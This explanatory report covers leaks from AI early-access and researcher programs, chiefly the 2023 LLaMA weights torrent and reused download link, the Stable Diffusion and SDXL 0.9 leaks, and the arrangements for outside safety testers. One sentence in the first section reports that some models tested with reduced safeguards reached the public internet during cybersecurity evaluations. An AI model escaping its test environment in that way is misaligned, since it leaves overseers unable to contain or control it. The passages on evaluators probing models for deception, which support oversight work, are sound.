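# Leaks from early-access and researcher-access programs for AI models

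## What do outsiders receive before an AI model is released, and what can leak?

Companies that develop large AI models usually let some outsiders use a new model before the public can. In an early-access program, the developer chooses people or organizations to use the model for weeks or months before its release. A researcher-access program gives approved researchers a model that the public does not get. This report calls participants in either type of program recipients.

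Most recipients keep to their terms, but a few have passed on what they received. In March 2023, Meta's language model LLaMA appeared online a week after the company began offering it to researchers. In November 2024, a group of artists testing OpenAI's video generator Sora let the public use it through their access. What a developer can do after a leak depends mostly on whether recipients had a copy of the model, as the LLaMA researchers did, or could only use it, as the Sora artists could.

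### Why developers let outsiders in

Meta set up the program to support research. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), which announced the program, the company argued that few researchers had the resources to train or run a large language model, and that this had hindered work on bias, toxic output and misinformation.

Developers also want outsiders to check their safety claims. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) mentions blind spots and "self-confirmation", the risk that a team finds in its own model what it expected to find. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of large AI developers, adds that outside assessors can bring expertise and independent methods. Sometimes developers want a wide variety of testers. In a submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI reported that more than 100 outsiders had looked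 for harmful behavior in its model GPT-4o before launch. Together they spoke 45 languages, and they had access to successive unfinished versions over several months.

Developers also give early access to customers, whose own work tests a model in ways a laboratory can't fully imitate. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, quoted an Anthropic spokesperson who called trials with a small group of early-access customers standard practice across the industry. Anthropic also planned to let organizations that defend their own code use that model, Claude Mythos, first, because it thought the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

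Publicity is an awkward fit with the other motives for early access, because a preview for executives or artists does the developer little good unless the guests talk about it afterwards, whereas a safety test needs no publicity. Nolan also described plans for a retreat at an English manor house where the heads of European companies would try out unreleased Claude capabilities.

### The file and the key

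A model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training, and for practical purposes they are the model. The largest version of LLaMA has 65 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 130 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive. The US research organization RAND (2024) put the weights of the most advanced models in the terabytes.

With API access, this file stays on the developer's server. (An API, or application programming interface, is a channel through which one program sends requests to another.) The recipient sends a question, the server runs the model and returns the answer, and the developer can keep a log of the exchange. Each request carries a credential, such as a key, token or account, which shows that it comes from an authorized user. OpenAI adopted this arrangement early for its strongest models. VentureBeat quotes an October 2023 statement in which the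 company said it shared the weights only with its partner Microsoft and gave other outsiders API access so that the weights would "remain controlled".

Suppose a developer lends the same model to two testers. Ana gets the model file, and Ben gets a key to use the model on the developer's servers. On Monday both post what they have on a public forum, and by evening two hundred strangers have downloaded Ana's file and two hundred have used Ben's key. The developer finds out on Tuesday and cancels the key, which immediately cuts off everyone using it. It can only ask the forum to delete Ana's post. The two hundred downloaded copies still work without the developer's servers, and anyone who has one can share it with more people.

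According to RAND, someone who obtains a model's weights needs only two other things to run it: computing power and the model's architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into. RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing power would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). An expert might be able to work out the architecture from the weights themselves. The holder can then use the model without restriction or monitoring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that when developers publish weights on purpose, nobody can recall them and users can more easily remove the safeguards. The same is true of leaked weights.

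Cancelling a key also has limits. Until the developer notices the leak and cancels Ben's key, the strangers using it can do whatever Ben could. Afterward, they still have any text, code or video they made with it.

### Who the recipients are

Academic applicants have received model files or access keys, depending on the program. Meta considered requests for LLaMA case by case, from universities, government bodies, civil-society groups and industry laboratories, and gave accepted applicants the weights under a noncommercial license. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program, as the company described it in 2023, gives researchers credits toward using its products, so participants receive an access key but no model files.

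Business customers mostly get API access under a commercial contract. The contract binds the company, but its employees use the model, and the developer may never have met them. Some customers receive weights to run on their own machines. By 2024, RAND had identified one certain leak of a leading model's weights, LLaMA, and one debatable case, a model that the French developer Mistral had given to a customer.

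Creative testers are artists, designers and filmmakers who try out image, video or music generators. They normally log in through a web page. They give the developer feedback and often provide finished pieces that it can show to others.

Red teamers look for harmful or unsafe behavior in a model at the developer's request. OpenAI's open call for red teamers in 2023 sought people in fields from chemistry and law to child safety, and did not require experience with AI. Participants could commit as little as five hours a year. OpenAI paid them for their time, and the work was covered by a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract to keep specified information secret.

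Specialist organizations do longer evaluations on similar terms. METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do on their own, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through the API in June 2026. It had access to the final model, a "railfree" version with fewer safeguards, and the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). METR worked under a standard NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication.

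OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with such assessors. They require the assessor to keep secret any unreleased model, everything the model produces, and the terms of the contract itself. The assessor must also set up procedures to reduce the risk of unauthorized use or disclosure. In one excerpt, the duty of secrecy ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which the assessor must protect for as long as they remain trade secrets.

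These contracts call the assessor a "Supplier", and the legal difference between an independent tester and a contractor can be small. Contractors are people or firms the developer pays for work such as rating a model's answers or running tests. They need credentials for the systems the job involves, and they also sign confidentiality terms. Payments vary widely. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, whereas Anthropic agreed in September 2026 to pay the consulting firm Accenture at least $1 billion over five years in a deal that includes embedded evaluators, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*.

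Government testers, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examine models under agreements with the developer. OpenAI lists both institutions among its partners. Their testing partly concerns cyberattacks and biological weapons. In those two fields, OpenAI has given outside testers versions with and without the usual safety measures, because testers can't learn what a model is capable of if it refuses to answer. A leaked credential for a version without those measures would give access to a more dangerous model than the one the public eventually gets.

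### Which leaks count

An access program can leak a model's weights, access to the model, or information about it. In a leak of weights, unauthorized people obtain a copy of the weights file. In a leak of access, they use the model through a recipient's credentials while the file stays with the developer. Leaked information can be a model's name, a screenshot of its answers, a test score, or know-how about its construction. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that such know-how has no single file to guard, and that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can convey some of it. Leaked information is as hard to call back as leaked weights, but knowing a model's name does not enable anyone to run it. The cases that follow are leaks of weights and of access.

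Theft by hackers is a separate problem with its own literature. The RAND report on protecting weights is mostly about attackers who break in. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct attack methods, used by attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to states. A recipient doesn't need most of these methods, because the developer has already handed over the file or the key. The two problems overlap when an intruder steals a recipient's password and uses the model with it, which is a leak of access even though the recipient never meant to share anything.

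Test environments have also failed to contain the models being tested. OpenAI has disclosed that some of its models reached the public internet during cybersecurity evaluations by outside testers, who were using versions with reduced safeguards. Nobody had passed a model or a credential to a third party.

Developers also leak information by mistake, as Anthropic did in March 2026 when it revealed the existence of Claude Mythos. The content management system for its blog gave every uploaded file a public address unless the user changed a setting, and nobody had changed it for close to 3,000 unpublished files. Two security researchers, Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, separately found the files, and Nolan reviewed them for the magazine *Fortune*. Many were discarded banners and logos, but the files also included plans for an execut retreat, a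 document whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave, and a draft post announcing Mythos as the most powerful model Anthropic had developed.

Anthropic blamed "human error" and closed the store to the public on March 26, after *Fortune* contacted the company. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reported that what appeared to be the drafts were circulating online by March 27, in two versions that differed only in the model's name. The early-access customers who were testing Mythos at the time were not involved. The leak exposed information about the model but did not give readers of the drafts access to it.

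### More outsiders, earlier

Outside access has grown since 2023. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists one evaluation made in partnership with developers for 2023, three for 2024 and six for 2025, though some of these reports came out after the model did. In early 2026 METR went further and examined the most capable internal models of several developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes this as an exercise to repeat at intervals, independent of public releases.

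OpenAI took similar steps in September 2026. On September 12, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish what they found. Ten days later, the company announced that outside groups could assess its models during training. Previously, they had mostly begun shortly before launch. Constantin noted at the time that OpenAI had named no partner and set no terms of access, but the company said it was in talks with groups including METR and Redwood Research.

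A document published the same day gave more detail. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI wanted assessors to ask, among other things, whether its training methods reward deception. For tests of safeguards, it proposed "grey box" access, which generally means more than sending questions and reading answers but less than a full view of a model's workings. Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

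The program that followed was more limited than Altman had promised. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, posted on November 16, named four groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and provided for a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied, in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that it expected to deepen the relationships over time and that assessors could ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

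## How did LLaMA's weights escape from Meta's researcher program, and what followed?

Meta announced LLaMA on February 24, 2023, and began taking applications from researchers who wanted the weights. On March 3, someone posted a torrent of them on the anonymous message board 4chan. A torrent lets people download large files in pieces from one another's computers, so there is no central copy to delete. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

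Many people wanted LLaMA. Meta reported that the version with 13 billion weights beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion, on most benchmarks, and that the largest version was competitive with the best models from Google and DeepMind. None of these competing models could be downloaded. But LLaMA was harder to use than a chatbot because it had been trained only to continue text, not to answer questions. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* compared it to an apartment block with power and plumbing but no doors, floors or furniture.

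### What the torrent contained

Accounts of the leak disagree on which day the weights were posted. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* puts the post on Thursday at about 9:45 p.m. Indian time, in a thread where 4chan users tried out chatbots for role play. The Verge and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* give Friday. Time zones don't explain the difference, since it was Thursday in the United States at that hour too.

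Sources also disagree about which versions leaked. Meta had trained four, with roughly 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. Analytics India Magazine mentions only the smallest and the largest, while *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the 4chan user posted the entire package.

The file sizes support the second account. Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who helped spread the model, listed them in *llama-dl*, a page of notes he posted with a download script. The list includes all four versions, which total 235 billion bytes. At two bytes per weight, that is enough for about 118 billion weights, close to the four versions' combined 117 billion. The smallest and largest versions alone would have needed only about 144 billion bytes.

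Presser also loaded his own copy into torrent software, which immediately began sharing the files with other users. Such software checks each piece against a checksum before sharing it, so his files must have matched the torrent's. He was working a day or so after the first post, and an earlier, smaller torrent may have existed, though "7B and 65B" could also be a slip for "7B to 65B". The engineer Matthew Di Ferrante compared the leaked version with the one Meta distributed and told The Verge that they matched.

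Meta kept LLaMA's code on GitHub, where anyone can propose changes by submitting a pull request. Someone soon submitted one to add the torrent link alongside the application form, to "save bandwidth". Analytics India Magazine took it as a dig at the application process. A second pull request offered another set of the weights.

### The link inside the torrent

Meta sent each accepted applicant a download link, which a short script used to fetch the weights from Meta's servers. Whoever made the torrent included the script with the weights and left the link in it.

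Presser told The Verge that he found the link because he was impatient, and he posted the transcript of the interview under his user name, shawwn (2023). His torrent download was going to take more than 16 hours, so he looked through the files that had already arrived, tried the link, and found that it still worked. Meta's servers sent him the weights at 220 megabytes per second, and within about half an hour he could start experimenting. He then announced this on Twitter and posted a script that used the same link. In his notes he conceded that using a private link meant for someone else might be illegal, but he thought Meta would not risk its reputation among researchers by pursuing people over something it advertised as open source.

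According to Presser, Meta closed the link within two hours of his announcement. An early version of his notes records the closure at 2:43 a.m. US Central time, probably on March 5, so the link had kept working for more than a day after the torrent appeared. Presser copied everything to a storage service that doesn't charge for outgoing traffic, and by 3:58 a.m. his script was using the copy. His announcement had drawn more than 140,000 views when he gave the interview, and he assumed that thousands of people had downloaded the model this way.

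Presser believed that Meta had generated a separate link for each applicant and could identify the leaker by looking up the leaked link in its list. He doubted that the leaker was a Meta employee, since the links went to approved outsiders. Analytics India Magazine described a "unique identifier code" in the leaked model, meant to catch leakers, but Presser found a link in a file next to the weights and did not mention any mark in the weights themselves.

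Meta refused to discuss the origin of the leak with The Verge. Neither the leaker's name nor any sanction against them is publicly known. Analytics India Magazine saw no sign of action in the first few days after the leak.

### How strict was the vetting?

Meta had promised to consider applications case by case, and Presser thought it had hand-picked the people it accepted. But The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA leak shows secure AI deployment is more of a pipe dream* (2023) cites many Reddit comments saying that Meta gave access "without much questioning". Anonymous comments are weak evidence, and people Meta turned down may have had less reason to post.

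Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer and 4chan user, turned the 13-billion-weight version of LLaMA into a chatbot on the messaging service Discord, where users prompted it to produce hate speech. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, Ortega said the copy was a legitimate download. If so, a process meant for researchers had given access to someone with plans other than research.

The scale of the program also makes close vetting unlikely. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who discussed the leak with Sayash Kapoor in *The LLaMA is out of the bag* (2023), estimated that thousands of people had access and thought it very likely that at least one would leak the weights. His estimate came from what he had read, not from Meta. If it is roughly right, Meta approved those people in less than two weeks. A slower process could have checked more affiliations, but the leaker may have had a valid one.

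In its announcement, Meta said it was "publicly releasing" LLaMA, then explained that people would have to apply for it. This wording made it easy to mistake real restrictions for a formality.

After the leak, Joelle Pineau, the managing director of Meta AI, said that the model was "not accessible to all" and that some had "tried to circumvent the approval process". Vice and CyberScoop attributed the same words to a spokesperson, who added that Meta still believed its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness. Circumventing approval better describes what the people who downloaded the torrent did than what the leaker did, since the leaker had almost certainly gone through the approval process and then broken the terms.

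Meta sent takedown notices to sites hosting the weights but did not otherwise change its approach. Guzman (2023) reported in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* that the company said it would not give up its open research practices. The Register reported that Meta would continue to share LLaMA, but only with selected researchers, according to a copy of the article posted to a technology forum by a user called erek (2023).

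### The senators' letter

Three months later, on June 6, 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak. They were the chair and the senior minority member of the US Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Hawley's office published the letter under the title *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023).

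The senators mainly accused Meta of negligence. Given the "seemingly minimal" protections, they wrote, the company should have known that LLaMA would spread widely, yet it appeared not to have meaningfully assessed that risk. They found LLaMA's documentation thin compared with what OpenAI had published about GPT-4. They also put the word "leak" in quotation marks and pointed out that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's commercial success. This comes close to suggesting that Meta didn't mind losing the weights. The senators gave no other evidence for that, and the takedown notices are some evidence against it.

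The senators also objected to the model's behavior. LLaMA complied when asked to write a note in which someone poses as a person's son and begs for money, a request that ChatGPT refused. The senators said that LLaMA would also produce answers involving self-harm, crime and antisemitism. Every copy behaved this way, including those that Meta had sent to approved researchers, but the leak put copies in the hands of many more people.

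In the letter, the senators asked Meta nine questions and requested answers by June 15. They wanted to know how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria. They asked which technical and administrative measures were supposed to stop the weights from spreading, whom Meta had consulted about the risk, and what it had done since to track the model's use. They also asked whether Meta had changed its policies and whether it had trained the model on any of its customers' data.

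One of their questions was whether Meta had considered giving researchers API access or letting them run the model in a restricted environment that Meta controlled. Either arrangement would have kept the weights at Meta. Narayanan had answered a similar question in March, when a colleague asked why researchers needed more than an API that the developer could monitor and shut off. Narayanan replied that some research requires the weights, such as work on whether language models build an internal model of the world, and on certain questions about bias and safety.

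Despite the letter's hostile tone, the senators accepted that openness could help outsiders find and fix vulnerabilities, and that a few closed systems could entrench the largest companies. Even so, people in open-source AI took the letter as a threat. According to Hey SoCal, Vipul Ved Prakash, the chief executive of the AI company Together, called it a "misguided attempt at limiting access to a new technology". Together had a stake because it ran a project to build an open counterpart to LLaMA.

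Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. No public answers from Meta to the nine questions are known, so it is still unclear how strict the vetting was.

### From the data center to the laptop

The cost of hardware initially seemed likely to limit LLaMA's spread. Stella Biderman, director of the nonprofit AI laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that computing power would be the "number one constraint", because most people did not own a machine that could run the largest version. Di Ferrante ran a copy on a workstation with four 24-gigabyte graphics cards.

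Users reduced the memory LLaMA needed through quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. At 8 bits instead of 16, the largest version needed 65 gigabytes. Within two days of the leak, someone was running it on a single Nvidia A100, a data-center processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, rented for $1.50 an hour. Other users fit the smallest version onto an Nvidia RTX 3060, a gaming graphics card.

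Over the first few days, people on Twitter largely agreed that LLaMA was bad. Presser traced the poor output to Meta's sample code, which had poor settings for choosing the next word. In particular, it lacked a penalty for repetition, so the model kept returning to the same sentence. Presser added one, adjusted the other settings and published the result. He then had LLaMA produce *Star Trek* material for a couple of hours and found it got most of the details right.

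On March 10, Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Sofia, released llama.cpp, a program for running LLaMA on a MacBook using only 4 bits per weight. This reduced the 7-billion-weight version to 4 gigabytes and the 13-billion-weight version to just under 8. *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* (Willison, 2023) describes how Willison, a programmer, ran the smaller version on a laptop that night and the larger one the next morning. He had expected to wait a few more years before he could run a GPT-3-class model on his own machine.

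Others tried cheaper devices. On March 12, Artem Andreenko ran the smallest version on a Raspberry Pi, a basic computer the size of a bank card, at about ten seconds per token. The next day, Anish Thite ran it on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token, or almost nine minutes for a 20-token sentence. Both were too slow for practical use, but they came within ten days of the torrent.

Meanwhile, a group at Stanford University had fine-tuned the smallest version of LLaMA to answer questions. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on examples of the desired behavior, in this case 52,000 instructions with suitable answers. The resulting model, Alpaca, performed comparably to one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models and cost little to make. The team put a demonstration online but took it down after it gave false and troubling answers. The team also held back the weights while it discussed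 the matter with Meta.

Willison's weblog quotes Andy Matuschak, who got confused while studying physics on a flight on March 20 and cleared up his question with a 13-billion-weight Alpaca running on his own machine. Stanford's Alpaca had 7 billion weights, so somebody else must have applied the same training method to a larger LLaMA. In an interview two weeks earlier, Presser had predicted that everyone would have a private ChatGPT within two years.

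### What depended on the leak

Presser's contributions clearly depended on the leak, because he had no authorized copy. Alpaca probably did not, since Stanford was the kind of applicant Meta had in mind and its team asked Meta before sharing anything derived from the weights. Ortega's chatbot, the most unpleasant of the early models built on LLaMA, also came from an authorized copy, if Ortega's account is right.

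llama.cpp is harder to place. The program contains no weights, and anyone with an approved copy could have written it. In April 2023 the programmer Justine Tunney (2023), who had helped to speed up its loading of models, still told new users to request access from Meta. But a program for running LLaMA at home is only useful to people who have LLaMA, and the torrent greatly increased their number. Without it, Gerganov would have had fewer users to report what worked on which machine. How many of them used leaked copies is unknown.

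Some of the projects that followed did not need a copy of LLaMA. Together's RedPajama, which began in April, aimed to rebuild LLaMA's training data from Meta's published description. The software company Databricks made its chatbot Dolly by training GPT-J, an older model that anyone could download, on the 52,000 examples Stanford had published for Alpaca.

The leak may therefore have changed the pace of this work more than its direction. Apart from the copies Presser distributed, none of the best-known descendants can be shown to have required the leak. It did change how people saw LLaMA's status. By the summer, Schneier on Security's *Big Tech Isn't Prepared for A.I.'s Next Chapter* was counting LLaMA among the "public models" on which hobbyists had built systems nearly as good as the largest ones, and VentureBeat was calling it open source. Its license was still noncommercial, and Meta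 had never released it to the public.

### Did the leak lead to Llama 2?

On July 18, 2023, Meta released Llama 2 together with Microsoft, in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. This time companies as well as researchers could get the weights and use them in commercial products, as long as they avoided a list of forbidden uses. Meta calls the model open source, but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of the term, disputes this because of such restrictions. By late September, people had downloaded the model 30 million times, according to a press article reposted on a mailing list as *Llama 2 AI is O/S .. 'because Zuck has balls'*.

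The leak could plausibly have pushed Meta in this direction. The application process had failed within a week, and the following months showed how much unpaid work outsiders would put into a model they could run themselves. Willison had predicted in March that LLaMA would remain a proof of concept unless Meta relaxed its license, and that people would move on to a fully open model. If Meta agreed, it had a reason to supply that model itself.

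However, there is no direct evidence that Meta reasoned this way, and there are other explanations. Meta was already inclined toward openness. It had presented the first LLaMA as part of its "commitment to open science" and had shared earlier language models with researchers in the same way. Its chief AI scientist saw a commercial case for open models. The reposted article quotes a former senior Facebook engineer who credited Zuckerberg's willingness to take a big risk on possible misuse. Meta also had another option after the leak. It could have moved to API access, as the senators' question implied, and avoided another leak of weights.

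Meta was still defending selective access in March, right after the leak, which also suggests that the leak didn't suddenly change its position. The leak may have contributed to the change that came by July, but only internal documents or the people who made the decision could show how much it mattered.

### The forecasts of harm

After the leak, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish wrote on Twitter, "Get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts," and called open-sourcing such models a terrible idea. Willison was delighted to have such a model on a laptop but listed similar dangers, including romance scams and automated radicalization, and worried most about radicalization. Companies such as OpenAI used to have some control over what people did with their models, but Willison pointed out that this no longer applied.

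Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that because the abilities of these models were largely unknown, every additional copy raised the chance that someone would discover a truly dangerous ability. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thought the leak had combined the drawbacks of open and closed release, because ordinary people still had little access to LLaMA but any malicious person who wanted it could get it.

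Kapoor and Narayanan replied that models only slightly less capable than LLaMA, such as GPT-J, had been freely available for years. People had predicted a wave of malicious use throughout that time, but they knew of no documented case apart from a research study. They argued that such cases were unlikely to have gone unreported, because other kinds of misuse had received plenty of attention, such as students cheating on homework and machine-written submissions swamping a science-fiction magazine. The people responsible wanted to save time or make money, not to hurt anyone. They also didn't need downloadable models, since ChatGPT would write an essay for anybody.

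Kapoor and Narayanan also suggested why the expected wave of misuse had not appeared. Writing lies is easy even without AI, they argued, so a machine that makes it easier removes no real obstacle. The hard part for spammers, they suggested, is finding the few people who will fall for a scam. They cited a paper arguing that scammers deliberately make their messages implausible so that only the most gullible will answer. The researcher Jenna Burrell, who had done years of fieldwork in Nigeria, objected that scammers' stories there had become more plausible over time. Kapoor and Narayanan later agreed that this was a good reason not to rely on the paper.

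They noticed a weakness in their own argument. The cost of a single message may hardly matter, but a model can also carry on a conversation that adapts to its victim, and they considered this the more serious threat for both disinformation and fraud. Presser had imagined a similar program that would phone grandparents all day and persuade them to give up their bank details, but still expected the benefits to outweigh the harm by at least ten to one.

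Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that the risk should be reconsidered if there were still no reports of malicious use after a few months, and that real attacks with AI-written malware would count against open release. The senators' letter, written three months after the leak, serves as a rough check, because the senators had every reason to list the worst cases they could find. For LLaMA, they mentioned automated profiles and conversations on the dating app Tinder, and wrong answers from Stanford's Alpaca. Their other examples of abuse involved other models or were things that LLaMA might be used for.

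So the wave had not visibly arrived by June, but people might have missed it. The sociologist Matthew Salganik raised this objection with Narayanan, comparing the problem to wildlife surveys, where biologists have to allow for species that are harder to spot. Narayanan thought software could detect machine-written text reasonably well in bulk, even if it often erred on single messages. Kapoor and Narayanan also wanted companies that host models to publish audits of how people abuse those models, but nobody can audit copies on private machines.

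Clearer cases have emerged since, involving Llama models in general. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model for intelligence work. In 2025 the security company Recorded Future described CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites that generated articles with uncensored versions of Llama 3 on its own servers. The second case supports the worry that propagandists would want a model no company could monitor. It doesn't show that CopyCop persuaded more people as a result, and Kapoor and Narayanan may still be right on that point. Meta was distributing Llama models openly by the time of these reports, so neither case is much evidence of the damage done by the 2023 leak.

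### Biderman's warning

Biderman was concerned about a different consequence. She told The Verge that if people did not respect good-faith attempts to share technology within legal and ethical limits, relations would become more adversarial and it would be "harder for people to release things". EleutherAI, which Presser had helped to start, publishes its own models for anyone to download. She and Presser disagreed about what an outsider owes to a company that shares a model under conditions, and she was not defending secrecy.

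*Runaway LLaMA* noted the irony that bad actors would use the leaked model freely while conscientious researchers kept to Meta's rules. An early example came from Stanford, where the Alpaca team withheld its model's weights out of respect for Meta's license, which thousands of other people were ignoring.

The larger effect that Biderman feared is difficult to find in Meta's case, since the company's next model, Llama 2, was easier to obtain than the last. Meta no longer minded who had the weights, so it didn't need to restore trust with academics before releasing them. Developers that do mind can't do the same. They may have become less willing to send weights to universities after March 2023, but developers rarely announce such refusals.

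## Does a leak matter if the model was about to be released anyway?

When LLaMA leaked, Meta had announced no plan to let the public download it. Three other models leaked after their developers had already promised to publish the weights: Stable Diffusion in August 2022, Stable Diffusion XL 0.9 in July 2023 and, apparently, Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. These leaks made little difference to the misuse that followed, because anyone could soon legally download much the same file and misuse it in the same ways. But a leak also ends the developer's last chance to change the model or call off the release, which is a serious loss only if the developer might have done either.

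### Stable Diffusion, August 2022

Stable Diffusion makes pictures from written descriptions. According to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022), just over a thousand researchers received the model in the second week of August. In its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, the startup Stability AI called this the first stage of the release and promised the public access "soon". More than 10,000 beta testers were already making 1.7 million images a day.

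The written terms of the research stage were strict. According to CompVis' *README from CompViz/stable-diffusion*, the developers' own description of the project, the weights were available only to academic researchers who asked for them, "to prevent misuse and harm". The model's license, posted by Rombach (2022) in *stable diffusion*, forbade recipients to pass the weights on, directly or indirectly, without the authors' consent. The accompanying documentation already listed impersonating people without their consent as a misuse.

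A copy reached 4chan within days. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* dates the leak to August 17, based on a single news article, but other accounts say August 19. The public release came on August 22, so the leak was three to five days early.

Nobody has publicly identified the leaker. Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's chief executive, said in a question-and-answer session that October, transcribed as imaginAIry's *Q&A with Emad Mostaque*, that the weights had leaked "when we released it for academia". This places the leak in the research stage, but he did not say who was responsible. The most likely source is one of the approved researchers, because there were so many of them. However, people at Runway, the Munich group, Stability AI and Hugging Face, the site that hosted the weights, could also have copied the file.

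### Would the deepfakes have happened anyway?

People on 4chan used the leaked model to make pornographic deepfakes (realistic fake images) of celebrities. ActuIA, a French trade publication, also reported this. The deepfakes are the best evidence that the leak did harm, since the people depicted had not agreed to them and could not get the pictures back.

Judging how much of this harm depended on the leak requires comparing the leaked model with the official one. *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License* (Esser, 2022), the developers' record of their changes, shows what they added on August 22. The new license allowed commercial use and redistribution but prohibited, among other things, harassing people and exploiting minors. The sample program for generating images gained a safety checker meant to reduce explicit output and an invisible watermark that identified images as machine-made.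 The release also included a slightly newer version of the model, 1.4, trained for 30,000 more steps than version 1.3, the latest that researchers had received.

None of this would have stopped someone determined to make fake nudes. The checker and the watermark were in the software that ran the model, so the weights worked just as well without them. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* said users could readily adjust the checker's settings. The developers also published version 1.3, so anyone who had downloaded it from 4chan could now get it from them.

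The official release had much the same result as the leak. Baio's *Opening the Pandora's Box of AI Art* (2022) reported that Reddit banned three forums for explicit Stable Diffusion images two days after the release, presumably because of an influx of fake celebrity nudes. The OECD's *AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Used for Non-Consensual Pornography and Misinformation* (2022) records the same bans and attributes the images to the open-source model, without mentioning a leak. Some of the images may have come from leaked copies, but no count separates them from the rest.

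The checker may still have had some effect on casual users, many of whom never change a default. The leaked copy came without it, but people who downloaded an unreleased model from 4chan in its first days were probably not casual users, so the missing checker can't have made much difference to what they did.

The official release would have made the later misuse of Stable Diffusion possible even if the 4chan leak had never happened. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) describes how quickly access to image generators has grown since Stable Diffusion came out. It examined 35,000 downloadable variants of Stable Diffusion and a later model, Flux, that people had adapted to depict particular individuals and posted on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. Civitai then agreed to remove them, according to the Oxford Internet Institute (2025), whose researchers did the study. Common Sense Media's *Stable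 Diffusion* reports even worse misuse, including lifelike images of child sexual abuse that people sold online.

The leak probably brought the misuse forward by less than a week. Anyone who appeared in a fake on August 20 was still harmed, and the leaker shares the blame for that, but without the leak the same harm would most likely have come the following week.

There is also no sign that the developers would have used those days to reconsider. Baio quotes an interview from before the release in which Mostaque said that people use technology "in horrible ways, and good ways as well" and that the benefits far outweighed the harm. He also thought the public had to get used to such models because they were coming "one way or another".

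### Stable Diffusion XL 0.9, summer 2023

Stability AI tried a research stage again the next year, with a much larger model. In late June 2023, it put Stable Diffusion XL 0.9 on its image-editing site Clipdrop and scheduled API access for June 26. Researchers could apply for the weights through Hugging Face, using an academic email address. The company wanted to collect feedback and refine the model before publishing version 1.0, which it planned for mid-July.

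Stability AI's *SDXL 0.9 Research License Agreement* made each license personal. Recipients could not publish, host or distribute the weights, and a breach ended the license automatically. The weights still appeared on torrent sites. Civitai (2023) recorded the leak in its guide to the model, which it began on July 7 and later updated. Civitai also noted that some testers and "community creators" had early access, so academic applicants were not the only possible source. It is not publicly known who leaked the file.

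Stability AI asked Hugging Face to remove leaked copies. In *Legal issue(s)*, multimodalart, a Hugging Face employee, told one user that the site would make their model collection private until the leaked model was gone, and the user deleted that model. Civitai also had a copy but kept it closed while waiting for Stability AI's permission.

By July 9 the company had changed course, and anyone could download version 0.9 from Hugging Face, still under the research license. Civitai saw no official announcement. Two days later the application form was back, but the company was now accepting every application. The company had also told Civitai that the model due on July 18 might be something between 0.9 and 1.0.

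Stability AI did not publicly explain the reversal, but the leak is the obvious explanation. Once the file was on torrent sites, the academic email requirement mainly held back people who respected it. With a form open to everyone, people at least agree to the license and get a file they can trust. The trusted file mattered because malicious files disguised as the new model were circulating. Civitai warned readers to avoid any copy in the older .ckpt format, which can hide harmful code, because the real model would come only in a safer format. A leak creates this danger by itself, because people know the model exists and want it but have no official copy to compare theirs with.

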